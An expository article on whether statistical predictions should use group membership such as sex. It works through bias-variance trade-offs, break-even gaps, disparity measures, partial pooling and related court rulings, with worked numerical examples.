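# Group-Aware and Group-Blind Predictions: Accuracy, Disparity and the Choice Between Them

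## Group-aware and group-blind predictions, risk and disparity

A statistical model can predict how someone will score on a maths test from facts such as age and education. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include the person's sex. A *group-aware* prediction takes the person's group as an input, so a woman and a man of the same age and education may get different predicted scores. A *group-blind* prediction leaves the group out, so the two always get the same predicted score. The group can also be a race or an age band, and the same choice comes up in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal sentencing.

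Adding group membership as an input often makes predictions more accurate. It also leads to different decisions for people whose other inputs are the same, which many people consider unfair and the law sometimes forbids. Whether accuracy and equal treatment conflict in a given case depends on how much the groups differ and how much data is available. It can also depend on whether a person makes the final decision using the prediction.

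Writers on fairness call the group-blind option "fairness through unawareness". It leaves group membership out of the model's inputs, but other inputs can stand in for it, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out. A person's address, for example, may carry information about race. A group-blind model can still produce quite different average predictions for two groups.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) presents a formal model of the choice. The first version was posted in October 2021. A one-page abstract with the same title, published at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, mentions only the theory (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022). A March 2023 draft added a laboratory experiment, and a revision followed that September. Gillis was still presenting the work in June 2025, with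 an abstract that also covers the decision-maker's preferences (Gillis, 2025).

Their predictors are about as simple as predictors get. The group-aware prediction for a person with features x and group g is the average outcome of the past cases that share both x and g. The group-blind prediction is the average outcome of all past cases that share x. An invented example, with a degree as the only feature, will do for most of what follows. Suppose the past cases are 100 men and 50 women, with these true mean scores:

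| | Men | Women | Group-blind prediction, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 72 (75 people) | 80 (25 people) | 74 |
| No degree | 40 (25 people) | 48 (25 people) | 44 |

Women score 8 points higher than men at each level of education. This is the *true gap* Δ, the difference between groups among people whose other features are the same. The group-blind prediction for graduates is 74 because three quarters of the graduates are men.

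### Risk: noise, bias and variance

*Risk* is the expected squared error of a decision on new cases, so lower risk means higher accuracy. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so an error of 10 points counts four times as much as an error of 5.

Risk splits into three parts. Take one kind of person, say women with a degree. Call a new woman's score Y, the true mean for women like her μ, and the decision about her d. The decision depends on which past cases happened to be in the data, so let m be its average over all the samples the designer might have drawn. Then

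Y − d = (Y − μ) + (μ − m) + (m − d).

Square both sides and average. The cross-products vanish, because Y − μ averages to zero and has nothing to do with the past data, while m − d averages to zero over samples. What remains is

risk = σ² + (m − μ)² + Var(d).

The first term is the *noise variance*, the spread of outcomes among people of the same group and features, which no predictor can remove. The second is the squared *bias*. Bias here is error in the same direction from one sample to the next, and has no connection with prejudice. The third is the *variance*, or how much the prediction changes when the designer draws a different sample. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that more data may reduce the variance, whereas using a simpler model tends to lower variance and raise bias.

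If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 around their mean, σ² is 100. The group-aware prediction for a woman with a degree averages 25 scores, so it has no bias and a variance of 100/25 = 4, for a risk of 104. The group-blind prediction averages 100 scores, so its variance is only 1, but it is 6 points too low for her, which adds 6² = 36 and brings the risk to 137. For a man with a degree, the risks are much closer, about 101 for the group-aware prediction and 105 for the group-blind one, because most of the pooled scores come from men.

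So leaving out the group adds bias but reduces variance. If the true gap were 1 point instead of 8, the reduction in variance would outweigh the added bias, and the group-blind prediction would be more accurate even for the woman. The *break-even gap* is the true gap at which the two predictions have equal risk.

College admissions provide a real example of this kind of bias. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, used one formula to predict first-year grades for 223,858 American students from their SAT scores and high-school grades. On average, women earned grades 0.09 points higher than predicted and men 0.11 points lower. Grades had a standard deviation of 0.81, and the paper describes errors of this size as minor. That is right for accuracy, since correcting the two averages would reduce the mean squared error by about 0.01, against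 a total variance of about 0.66. But the formula underpredicts women's grades on average, so a college that admits or funds students by a cutoff on the predicted grade would turn away some women because of these errors.

### Three measures of disparity

Fairness researchers measure differences between groups in several ways, and which model looks fairer can depend on the measure. The *decision disparity* is d(x, 1) − d(x, 0), the decision for someone in group 1 with features x minus the decision for someone in group 0 with the same features. The *average gap* is the difference between the two groups' mean decisions, without holding their other features fixed. The *error gap* is the difference between the two groups' risks.

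In the test example, let women be group 1. Assume that the past cases represent the population and that there is enough data to ignore variance.

| Women minus men | Group-aware | Group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Decision disparity | +8 | 0 |
| Average gap | 0 | −7.5 |
| Error gap | 0 | +19 |

The second row reflects differences in education. Three quarters of the men have degrees but only half of the women do, which offsets the women's higher scores at each education level, so both groups' true average is 64. The group-aware predictions also average 64 for each group. The group-blind predictions average 66.5 for men and 59 for women, because they reflect men's higher rate of degrees but not women's higher scores at the same level. The third row is due entirely to bias. Squared bias averages 7 for men and 26 for women, who are the minority in the data and whose scores the pooled average fits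 worse.

The group-blind model is therefore the fair one by decision disparity and the unfair one by the other two measures. Small changes to the set-up would change these results. If equal shares of men and women had degrees, the group-blind model would have no average gap and the group-aware model would have an 8-point gap.

Published studies differ in which disparity they measure. Gillis and her co-authors define disparity in their model as the decision disparity, but the main outcome of their experiment is an average gap. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) also tests the average gap, in predictions of school grades in maths and Portuguese, and finds no significant difference by sex in maths. A girl and a boy with identical records may still have received different predicted grades. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical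 Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, use the absolute value of the error gap. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits that gap into differences in noise, bias and variance, which call for different remedies. A difference in bias suggests that the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups, while a difference in variance may only mean that one group has fewer cases.

Closing the average gap without using the group can greatly increase squared error. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) gives the smallest possible increase as p(1 − p)D²/R². Here p is one group's share of the cases, D is the average gap in the best prediction that does not use the group, and R² is the fraction of the variation in group membership that the other inputs explain. In the test example p is 1/3, D is −7.5 and R² is 0.0625, so the increase is 200, twice the noise variance.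 It is this large because education is the only input left, and a group-blind model can close its average gap only by ignoring education and predicting 64 for everybody. The group-aware model has no average gap in this example.

### A real gap and the case for ignoring it

A small decision disparity is clearly desirable when the groups do not truly differ. The case for one is less obvious when they do, but one reason is that the data may reflect past discrimination. If a bank once gave women worse terms, and women defaulted more often as a result, a group-aware model would correctly predict the difference and help to prolong it.

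Another reason is that group membership may be a proxy for an unmeasured cause. Marini and colleagues list early schooling, home environment, how well students settle in, and the choice of courses with harsher or more lenient grading as possible causes of the gap in college grades. If course choice is the cause, a sex-aware formula unjustifiably raises the predicted grade of a woman who picks harshly graded courses. It would be better to include course choice in the model, but a college choosing among applicants may not have that data.

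The law can also require equal treatment whatever the statistics show. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension plan that charged female employees more than male ones. Women live longer on average, so a pension for the average woman cost more. The Court accepted this but still found that the plan broke the federal law against employment discrimination, because it treated a person in a way "which, but for that person's sex, would be different". This nearly matches the definition of decision disparity. The Court reasoned that the statute protects individuals, and that what is true of women as a class may be false of a particular woman paying into the plan. Fallah and colleagues note that lawyers commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out separate credit models for different groups.

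Some researchers add that leaving out the group may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) notes that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so a designer may be free to pick a group-blind one. It also finds that including protected attributes in logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, can easily widen the average gap. *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* finds that models that flag students at risk of failing or dropping out put weight on demographic features when they have them, but can be as accurate without them. Such findings depend on the data. In the test example, where women are 8 points ahead at every level, the group-blind model loses accuracy.

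The case for the more accurate rule is strongest where the prediction decides who gets help. Hounzinhin and colleagues describe software tutors that choose a student's next exercise by predicting how likely the student is to answer correctly. When a designer removes a real difference between two groups from the predictions, students in the weaker group appear more likely to succeed than they are. A tutor that offers help when predicted success is low will therefore give them less help. The extra error looks small, about 0.02 on the Brier score (the mean squared error of a predicted probability), but it is consistently in one direction within each group. The researchers did not run a tutor with real students, so the lost help is an inference from how such tutors work, though a strong one.

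A court has also accepted accuracy as a reason to consider group membership. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. One question before the state's highest court in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* was whether such a score violates due process by taking gender into account. Both sides agreed that men reoffend more often on average. As MPR News reported in *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), the court found that considering gender therefore promotes accuracy, and it allowed the tool with written warnings about its shortcomings. This court and the court in *Manhart* each accepted that the group difference before it was real, but they reached opposite conclusions about using it. The rulings do not contradict each other, because *Manhart*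 was decided under an employment statute.

*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, an education research paper, takes the middle position that designers should generally collect demographic data to check whether a model is fair but keep it out of the predictions. It weighs the complaint that leaving out race is a form of "color-blind" racism against the concerns that including it could reinforce bias and that the categories are crude.

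### Automation and assistance

The discussion so far has assumed that the prediction is the decision. *Fairness of Machine-Assisted Decisions*, a summary by Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science of a seminar by Spiess, distinguishes this arrangement, called *automation*, from *assistance*, in which a person sees the algorithm's output and then decides.

Predictions often assist human decision-makers when the stakes are high, partly because people want somebody to be accountable. Gillis and her co-authors note that the AI law the European Union proposed in 2021 would have required humans to keep authority over high-risk decisions.

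The distinction between automation and assistance matters particularly for disparity. Under automation, a group-blind prediction has a decision disparity of zero by construction. Under assistance, sex can still affect the decision, because the person deciding usually knows whether the test-taker is a man or a woman and may adjust the predicted score for that reason, sometimes because of mistaken beliefs about the groups. Risk and the three disparities then have to describe the person's decisions. *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a policy paper from Queen's University in Canada, makes the same distinction for regulators between evaluating a model and evaluating the decision process around it. For example, a Wisconsin judge reads the COMPAS score as one part of a longer report on the defendant, so an audit of the scores alone would not show how far sentences differ between men and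 women.

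## Two groups of equal size: when knowing the group lowers the error

In the simplest case that Gillis and colleagues consider, everyone has the same features and the two groups are the same size. Suppose a designer has the maths scores of n graduates, half women and half men, and wants to predict the score of a new graduate, who is equally likely to be a woman or a man. Scores have the same standard deviation σ within each group, and the two group means differ by the true gap Δ.

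In the examples below, σ is 10 and the true means are 78 for women and 74 for men, so Δ is 4. The calculations treat the recorded scores as correct, which is a strong assumption in some of the medical cases discussed later.

### Where the two risks cross

The group-aware prediction has no bias, but it averages only the n/2 scores from the person's own group, so its variance is σ² divided by n/2, or 2σ²/n. Adding the noise variance gives

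aware risk = σ² + 2σ²/n = σ²(1 + 2/n).

The group-blind prediction averages all n scores, which halves the variance to σ²/n. On average it lies midway between the two group means, at 76, so it is Δ/2 too low for women and Δ/2 too high for men. Squaring removes the sign, and the risk is the same for both groups:

blind risk = Δ²/4 + σ²(1 + 1/n).

The group-blind error minus the group-aware error is Δ²/4 − σ²/n. Knowing the group therefore lowers the error when the true gap, in either direction, exceeds the break-even gap of 2σ/√n.

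| Past cases (n) | Group-aware risk | Group-blind risk | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 112.5 | 110.25 | 5 |
| 25 | 108 | 108 | 4 |
| 100 | 102 | 105 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 104 | 0 |

(Twenty-five people cannot split into two equal groups, so strictly the risks cross between 24 and 26.)

The break-even gap equals the standard error of the estimated gap, which is the typical size of the error in estimating Δ from the data. The estimate is the women's average minus the men's average. Each average has variance 2σ²/n, so the difference has variance 4σ²/n and standard error 2σ/√n. The two quantities match because the group-aware and group-blind predictions differ only in the gap they use. The group-aware prediction is the overall average plus half the estimated gap for a woman, or minus half of it for a man. The group-blind prediction is the overall average alone, which amounts to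 guessing that the gap is zero. That guess is wrong by Δ, while the estimated gap is wrong by a random amount whose typical size is 2σ/√n.

Econometricians knew the general form of this rule long before the fairness literature used it. Roehrig (1984), in *Optimal critical regions for pre-test estimators using a Bayes risk criterion*, describes it for the choice of whether to add a variable to a regression. The variable's "true t" is its real coefficient divided by the standard error of its estimate. If the true t is below one, leaving the variable out lowers the squared error, even though the variable matters. In the test example, the true t is 0.8 with 16 cases, 1 with 25 and 2 with 100.

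The number n counts only the past cases that share all of a person's features, not the whole data set. Ten yes-or-no features divide people into 1,024 types, so a data set of 10,000 people has only about ten cases of each type. With σ = 10, the break-even gap is then about 6.3 points. The 4-point gap is smaller than that, so the group-blind prediction has a lower error than the group-aware one.

That result depends on using plain averages, which require the designer to estimate a separate gap for every type of person. A regression that assumes the same gap for all types can estimate it from all 10,000 cases, and its break-even gap is only 0.2 points if the groups are equally large within each type. Whether group membership helps therefore depends on the model as well as the amount of data. If the gap varies between types, the regression's assumption introduces some bias.

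In the college grades that Marini and colleagues studied, 0.20 points separated women from men. If the groups were equal in size, the break-even gap would fall to 0.20 points at about 66 students. A college with records of a few hundred students could probably improve its predictions by adding a single sex term to the formula.

### Disparity does not shrink with more data

The group-blind prediction has a decision disparity of zero for any n. The disparity of the group-aware prediction is the estimated gap. Its expected value is Δ, which is 4 points here, whether n is 16, 100 or a million. More data lowers the risk of the group-aware prediction and makes its disparity vary less around Δ.

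With few cases, the estimated gap between women and men varies widely from sample to sample. Its standard deviation is 2σ/√n, which is 5 points with 16 cases and 2 points with 100. If scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate has the wrong sign in about 21% of samples of 16 and about 2% of samples of 100. In those samples, the group-aware model predicts higher scores for men although women do better on average.

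A group-aware model also treats the groups differently when there is no true gap. If Δ were zero, the expected disparity would be zero, because positive and negative errors cancel over many samples. But a designer usually trains a model on one sample and applies it to everybody. With 16 cases, the estimated gap would average about 4 points in one direction or the other, which is as large as the true gap in the main example. With 100 cases, it would average about 1.6 points. Expected disparity therefore understates how unequally a model trained on little data can treat people.

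### The trade-off regime and the dominance regime

When the true gap is larger than the break-even gap, the group-aware prediction has lower risk and higher disparity. This is the *trade-off regime*, which in the test example covers every n above 25. When the true gap is smaller, the group-blind prediction has both lower risk and lower disparity. This is the *dominance regime*, where adding group membership to improve accuracy instead reduces it and also gives up equal treatment.

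As n grows, the break-even gap shrinks towards zero, so any true gap, however small, eventually exceeds it and the designer moves from the dominance regime to the trade-off regime. The conflict between accuracy and equal treatment is therefore sharpest for organisations with large data sets. In the table above, the group-aware risk falls towards 100 with unlimited data, while the group-blind risk never falls below 104. The difference of 4 is the squared bias, Δ²/4.

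Fallah and colleagues find a similar division in a different problem, where one linear model is used for two groups. Most of the estimation loss comes from random error in the estimated coefficients when the groups are alike, and from a bias that grows with the difference between the groups when they are very different.

In the trade-off regime with 100 cases, using the group-blind model raises the risk from 102 to 105. The typical error, which is the square root of the risk, rises from 10.1 points to 10.25, a difference few people would notice in a single prediction. But, as with the college grades, the added error is in one direction within each group, which matters at a cutoff.

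Gillis and colleagues interpret leaving out the group as a form of regularisation, which means deliberately restricting a model so that it follows the noise in its data less closely. This explains how withholding a relevant fact can improve a model. It also suggests that leaving out the group is a crude restriction, since it sets the estimated gap to exactly zero. Gillis and colleagues leave richer kinds of regularisation and pooling for later work.

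### Using only part of the estimated gap

A designer can also use only part of the estimated gap, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. If w is the fraction used, the prediction for a woman is the overall average plus w times half the estimated gap, and the prediction for a man is the overall average minus the same amount. A w of 0 gives the group-blind prediction and a w of 1 gives the group-aware one.

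The risk follows from the same steps as before. On average the prediction uses only wΔ/2 of the Δ/2 that it needs, so its bias is (1 − w)Δ/2. The estimated half-gap has variance σ²/n, and multiplying it by w multiplies the variance by w². The overall average contributes σ²/n whatever w is. With equal groups its error is uncorrelated with the error in the estimated gap, so the parts simply add up:

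risk = σ²(1 + 1/n) + (1 − w)²Δ²/4 + w²σ²/n.

The expected disparity is wΔ. In the test example this gives:

| Fraction w | Expected disparity | Risk, n = 16 | Risk, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (group-aware) | 4 | 112.5 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 110.4 | 101.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 109.1 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 108.8 | 102.25 |
| 0.39 | 1.6 | 108.7 | 102.6 |
| 0 (group-blind) | 0 | 110.25 | 105 |

With 100 cases, reducing w from 1 to 0.8 lowers both the disparity and the risk. At 0.6 the risk is the same as for the group-aware prediction, but the expected disparity falls from 4 points to 2.4. Halving the disparity to 2 points adds only 0.25 to the risk, while removing the other half adds a further 2.75. So even in the trade-off regime, the first reductions in disparity add little or nothing to the risk.

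With 16 cases, the best fraction of the estimated gap to use is about 0.39, and its risk of 108.7 is lower than that of either pure model. The dominance regime therefore applies only to the comparison between the two pure models. Even in that regime, a designer who cares only about accuracy would use some of the estimated gap, so a small conflict between accuracy and equal treatment remains.

A compromise can also help in other cases. *How useful is a wrong model?* (2026) proves that, for linear models, moving noisy estimates towards a simpler, incorrect model lowers their total squared error for some range of weights. Here, the simpler model is the one with no gap. The paper also proves that every mixture is more accurate than the simpler model if that model's squared error from being wrong exceeds the noise it removes. In the trade-off regime, then, giving the estimated gap any weight,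 however small, is more accurate than ignoring it.

*A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) derives how much error partial fairness adds when the designer knows the true relationships and there is no estimation error. Its measure of unfairness is based on the average gap, or more exactly on the squared distance between the two groups' whole distributions of predictions. In the one-feature model the average gap equals the decision disparity, because everybody has the same features. The best partly fair predictor is a weighted average of the unrestricted predictor and the completely fair one. Halving the measure of unfairness adds only about 8.5% as much error as removing it, but because the measure is a squared distance, this shrinks the gap by only 29%. Halving the gap adds a quarter as much error as removing it. In the test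 example, halving the gap adds 1 to the error and removing it adds 4. With 100 cases the increases are smaller, 0.25 and 3, because using less of the estimated gap also removes some noise.

Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, offer a practical way to do this in a regression. They use a ridge penalty, a term that grows with the size of the coefficients and so pulls them towards zero, but apply it only to the coefficients of sensitive attributes such as sex. They increase the penalty until those attributes account for no more than a chosen share of the variance the model explains. On six data sets, their method predicted more accurately than two earlier fair-regression methods at the same level of fairness.

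If women are coded as +1 and men as −1 in the test example, a penalty of size λ is equivalent to using the fraction w = n/(n + λ). The risk is lowest when λ = 4σ²/Δ², which is 25 for every sample size. The best fraction is therefore 16/41 with 16 cases, 25/50 with 25 and 100/125 with 100. The group-aware and group-blind risks are equal when the number of cases is also 25.

Scutari and his colleagues aim at the average gap, so when the groups differ in other features, their method first removes from those features whatever sex can predict and then shrinks the sex coefficient. As a result, two people with the same record can receive different predictions even at the strictest setting.

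Partial pooling is less useful where people object in principle to using group membership. An expected disparity of 2 points would fail the test in *Manhart* just as one of 4 points would, so a designer under such a rule has to choose w = 0.

### Choosing the fraction without knowing the gap

The best fraction depends on the true gap Δ, which the designer does not know. The choice between the pure models also depends on Δ, because the break-even rule compares the standard error with the true gap, not the estimated one. With 25 cases the estimate has a standard error of 4 points, so an estimated gap of 4 is compatible with a true gap of zero and with one of 8.

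Designers often include a variable only if its estimated coefficient is statistically significant, which works poorly here. With 100 cases the true t is 2, so the estimated gap passes the usual 5% test in only about half of all samples. In the other half, the designer drops a variable that would have lowered the risk. Roehrig explains that no threshold for such a test is best for every true value, so a sensible choice must use prior information about the likely size of the gap.

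He finds, somewhat surprisingly, that the best choice between including and excluding the variable does not depend on the estimated gap if σ is known and the designer, having no idea which group is ahead, describes gaps of this kind by a normal prior distribution centred on zero. The designer should include the variable if the variance of the estimate is smaller than the variance of the prior. If gaps in test scores typically have a standard deviation of 4 points, the designer should include sex when there are more than 25 cases, whatever the estimated gap.

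If the designer expects one group to be ahead, the rule can even reverse the usual test. With 16 cases and a firm prior belief that women lead by about 4 points (with a standard deviation of about 2.2), the designer should include sex only if the estimated lead is between 0 and 10 points. An estimated lead of 15 would be further from the most plausible value than zero is. Roehrig adds that averaging the prior belief with the estimate gives a lower expected error than either using the estimate in full or leaving sex out.

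Another approach is to estimate the best fraction from the same data. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Empirical MSE Minimization to Estimate a Scalar Parameter*, study this for any two estimates where one is unbiased but noisy and the other is less noisy but possibly biased, such as the women's average and the overall average. Their formula here gives w = G²/(G² + 4σ²/n), where G is the estimated gap. With 100 cases, an estimated gap of 4 gives the ideal fraction of 0.8, but an estimate of 2 gives 0.5 and an estimate of 6 gives 0.9.

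Errors in the fraction use up some of the benefit. If scores are normally distributed and the designer knows σ, the risks in the test example come out as follows:

| Rule | n = 16 | n = 25 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 110.25 | 108 | 105 |
| Group-aware | 112.5 | 108 | 102 |
| Include sex only if significant at 5% | 112.2 | 109.0 | 103.4 |
| Fraction estimated from the data | 110.5 | 107.1 | 102.2 |
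| Best fraction, if Δ were known | 108.7 | 106 | 101.8 |

Estimating the fraction is better than testing for significance at all three sample sizes. It does not always beat the better of the two pure models, but it always comes close, whereas each pure model does badly at one end of the table. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille prove a similar result for large samples. Their mixture can do worse than the unbiased estimate, but its largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. In the test example with 100 cases, the mixture's risk is about 0.53 lower than the group-aware prediction's if there is no true gap. It is at most about 0.25 higher, when the true gap is around 5 or 6 points.

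With many features there is no simple formula for the best fraction, so designers usually choose it by cross-validation, fitting the model with several fractions on one part of the data and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. In *Pretraining and the Lasso*, Craig, Pilanci and colleagues (2024) use cross-validation to set a parameter α that runs from roughly one common model (α = 0) to a separate model for each group (α = 1). Their method fits a common model to all the groups, multiplies its prediction by 1 − α and subtracts the result from the outcome. It then fits a separate model for each group to the remainder.

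Their groups are types of cancer. An earlier study of ten cancers had shown the expected effect of sample size. One model for all ten predicted survival about as well as separate models, and slightly better for the rarer cancers, such as those of the head and neck. Craig and her colleagues tried their blend on 714 patients, each with one of three cancers, predicting from gene activity how long a patient would stay free of disease. They measured accuracy by the C-index, the proportion of pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, so 0.5 is chance.

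| C-index on held-out patients | Pancreatic (72 patients) | Prostate (384) | Stomach (258) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common model | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Separate models | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Blend | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The blend did at least as well as both extremes for each cancer. The improvement was largest for the smallest group, as one would expect if separate models do worse because they have too little data. But the researchers held out only a fifth of the patients for testing, including about 14 with pancreatic cancer, and a C-index from so few patients is very uncertain. The overall improvement from 0.63 to 0.69 is better evidence, though it comes from a single split of the data.

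This kind of cross-validation selects the fraction based only on accuracy, so a designer who also wants to limit disparity should treat that fraction as an upper limit. In the test example with 100 cases, the most accurate fraction is 0.8, but the designer could go as low as 0.6 and still match the accuracy of the full group-aware model.

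## Unequal groups, and other features that reveal the group

In most real data one group is larger than the other. Gillis and colleagues prove that a break-even gap exists for any number of past cases in each group, but they calculate its size only for equal groups. Their risk formulas give the size of the gap for any group shares.

Suppose that women make up a share p of the n graduates in the data, and the same share of the new graduates whose scores the designer wants to predict. The group-aware prediction averages pn scores for a woman and (1 − p)n scores for a man. Its average variance is

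p × σ²/(pn) + (1 − p) × σ²/((1 − p)n) = 2σ²/n.

The smaller group's predictions are noisier, but fewer people receive them. The group shares therefore cancel, and the group-aware risk is σ²(1 + 2/n), as it was for equal groups.

The group-blind prediction moves towards the mean of the larger group. On average it is (1 − p)Δ too low for a woman and pΔ too high for a man. Weighting the two squared errors by the group shares gives p(1 − p)Δ², so

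blind risk = σ²(1 + 1/n) + p(1 − p)Δ².

The two risks are equal when the true gap is σ/√(np(1 − p)). This break-even gap is again the standard error of the estimated gap, and it reduces to the earlier 2σ/√n when p = 1/2.

With σ = 10 and a gap of 4 points, equal groups reach break-even at 25 cases. If only a tenth of the graduates are women, break-even takes about 69 cases, because the pooled average is already nearly right for the men. But the number of women in the data at break-even falls from about 12 to about 7. The data include enough men to estimate their average precisely, so almost all the noise comes from the women's average. When women are very rare, break-even takes about σ²/Δ² of them, which is 6 or 7 here.

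### The smaller group has more at stake

The average risk hides a large difference between the groups. With women at a tenth of the data, the risks are:

| Past cases | Group | Group-aware risk | Group-blind risk | Gain from knowing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Women (5) | 120 | 114.96 | −5.04 |
| | Men (45) | 102.22 | 102.16 | −0.06 |
| | Everyone | 104 | 103.44 | −0.56 |
| 100 | Women (10) | 110 | 113.96 | 3.96 |
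| | Men (90) | 101.11 | 101.16 | 0.05 |
| | Everyone | 102 | 102.44 | 0.44 |

The average gain is A = p(1 − p)Δ² − σ²/n. Subtracting the group-aware risk from the group-blind risk for women gives (1 − p)²Δ² − σ²(1 − p)/(pn), which equals A(1 − p)/p. For men, the result is Ap/(1 − p). Both multipliers are positive, so the two groups start to benefit at the same true gap, and neither gains accuracy while the other loses it. Women are a tenth of the people here, so a woman's gain or loss is nine times the average and a man's is a ninth of it. Women therefore receive nine tenths of the total gain or loss.

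At 100 cases, the choice changes the overall risk by less than half a point in 102 but the women's risk by nearly 4 points, so a designer who looks only at the average might treat the choice as unimportant.

The designer may also apply the model to a population with different group shares. If women were a tenth of the past cases but are half of the new graduates, the average gain at 100 cases rises from 0.44 to 2.0. The break-even gap does not change, because it is the same for both groups.

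Partial pooling also helps the smaller group most. At 100 cases, the best fraction of the estimated gap to use is 0.59, which lowers the women's risk to 106.3, compared with 110 for the group-aware prediction and 114 for the group-blind one. At 50 cases, the best fraction is 0.42 and the women's risk is 109.5. The men's risk barely changes at either sample size. A designer with few cases from a minority can therefore do better with partial pooling than with either pure model.

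### When one group is harder to predict

The agreement between the groups depends on equal noise, which Gillis and colleagues assume for simplicity. Suppose instead that 100 graduates, half of them women, have the same 4-point gap, but the noise variance is 300 for men and 20 for women. Each group-aware prediction averages 50 scores, so its variance is 6 for men and 0.4 for women. The group-blind prediction has a variance of 1.6 and a squared bias of 4, which together add 5.6 to each group's risk. Knowing the group therefore raises the risk for men by 0.4 and lowers it for women by 5.2.

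The women would be better off with their own average even if there were no true gap, because pooling mixes the men's noisy scores into their prediction. With equal shares, this happens whenever one group's noise variance is less than a third of the other's. The men gain from the group-aware prediction only if the gap exceeds about 4.2 points. Averaged over everyone, the break-even gap is still the standard error of the estimated gap, about 2.5 points. Between 2.5 and 4.2 points, adding sex to the model lowers the overall risk but raises the men's.

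A designer could predict women's scores from the women's average and men's scores from the pooled average. This rule has the lowest risk for both groups and halves the expected decision disparity to 2 points. However, it is hard to defend to the people concerned, because it uses women's scores in men's predictions but not the reverse.

Fallah and colleagues find a related effect when one linear model serves two groups. Part of the estimation error raises one group's risk and lowers the other's by amounts that cancel in the weighted total. They recommend checking each group's risk as well as the total when deciding how many cases to collect from each group. In the example with unequal noise, someone who saw only the average gain of 2.4 would not know that half the people lose.

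### Features that stand in for the group

When people differ in other features, the share of women also varies from one kind of person to another. Let p(x) be the share of women among people with features x, and Δ(x) the true gap among them. With enough data to ignore variance, leaving out the group adds the average over all people of

p(x)(1 − p(x))Δ(x)².

In the first test example, with an 8-point gap, women are a quarter of the people with a degree and half of those without. The added error is 12 for people with a degree and 16 for those without, or 13.3 on average.

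The factor p(x)(1 − p(x)) is largest, at 1/4, when the features give no information about the group and the groups are equally common. It falls to zero as the features identify the group more accurately. Suppose again that half of the graduates are women and the gap is 4 points, but the designer also knows each graduate's first name. Nine tenths of graduates with a typically female name are women, and nine tenths of those with a typically male name are men. A group-blind model that uses names predicts 77.6 for graduates with typically female names and 74.4 for those with typically male names. Leaving out sex now adds 1.44 to the risk instead of 4.

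This model's decision disparity is still zero, but its predictions average 2.56 points higher for women than for men, which is almost two thirds of the true difference. The remaining error falls mostly on people whose names are untypical of their gender. The prediction is 3.6 points too low for a woman with a male-typical name and 0.4 points too low for other women.

Names also make the group harder to use. Each kind of name has a 10:90 mix of the sexes, so a designer who takes separate averages for men and women needs about 69 cases of each kind of name, or 139 altogether, before adding sex improves accuracy. Some types of people may have no past cases from one group. If women are a tenth of the people of some type, a sample of 20 people of that type contains no women about 12% of the time, and the designer then cannot calculate a group-aware average for women of that type.

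This is one possible reason why some models that flag students at risk are as accurate without demographic features as with them. The other possible reason is that Δ(x) is small in those data. The model reproduces a group difference through other inputs only in the first case.

Hounzinhin and colleagues show how much of a gap a model can reproduce in this way. They trained a neural network on pupils' past answers to maths questions on Eedi, a learning platform, to predict whether each pupil would get the next question right. The network had no information on which pupils were eligible for financial support. Eligible pupils answered correctly 8.2 percentage points less often than the others, and the network predicted a gap of 4.8 points. In one test on pupils with long histories, the observed gap was 10.0 points, and the network predicted a gap of 6.3 points from 25 past answers and 8.7 points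 from 50 or 100.

Short-term accuracy may not show what group information adds to a forecast. The same researchers fitted a model of how students' scores change, with separate terms for each group, and then switched the group terms off. Its one-step forecasts were then as accurate as those of a model fitted without the group. Over 25 steps on Eedi, however, it forecast a gap between groups of only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the full group-aware model and an observed gap of 8.5. Differences too small to matter at one step can add up when a designer feeds each forecast into the next.

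### The cost of closing the average gap as well

Some designers leave out the group and also require the two groups' average predictions to be equal. Hounzinhin and colleagues tested their formula for the smallest error this adds, p(1 − p)D²/R², on simulated data for which they knew the true answer.

Each simulated student had six numerical features, and the outcome was a weighted sum of these plus noise with a variance of 1. Two fifths of the students belonged to a group whose features were shifted in one direction. The researchers varied the direction of the shift and its size, which changed R² (how well the features explain group membership). In the "useless" regime, the shift did not affect the outcome. In the "aligned" regime, it ran exactly along the combination of features that predicts the outcome, and in the "partly aligned" regime, its direction was between the two. Students with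 identical features had the same expected outcome whatever their group, so the true gap was zero and leaving out the group did not increase the error. The table gives the extra error from closing the average gap.

| | R² = 0.01 | R² = 0.11 | R² = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly aligned | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Aligned | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Aligned, if the model may use the group | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

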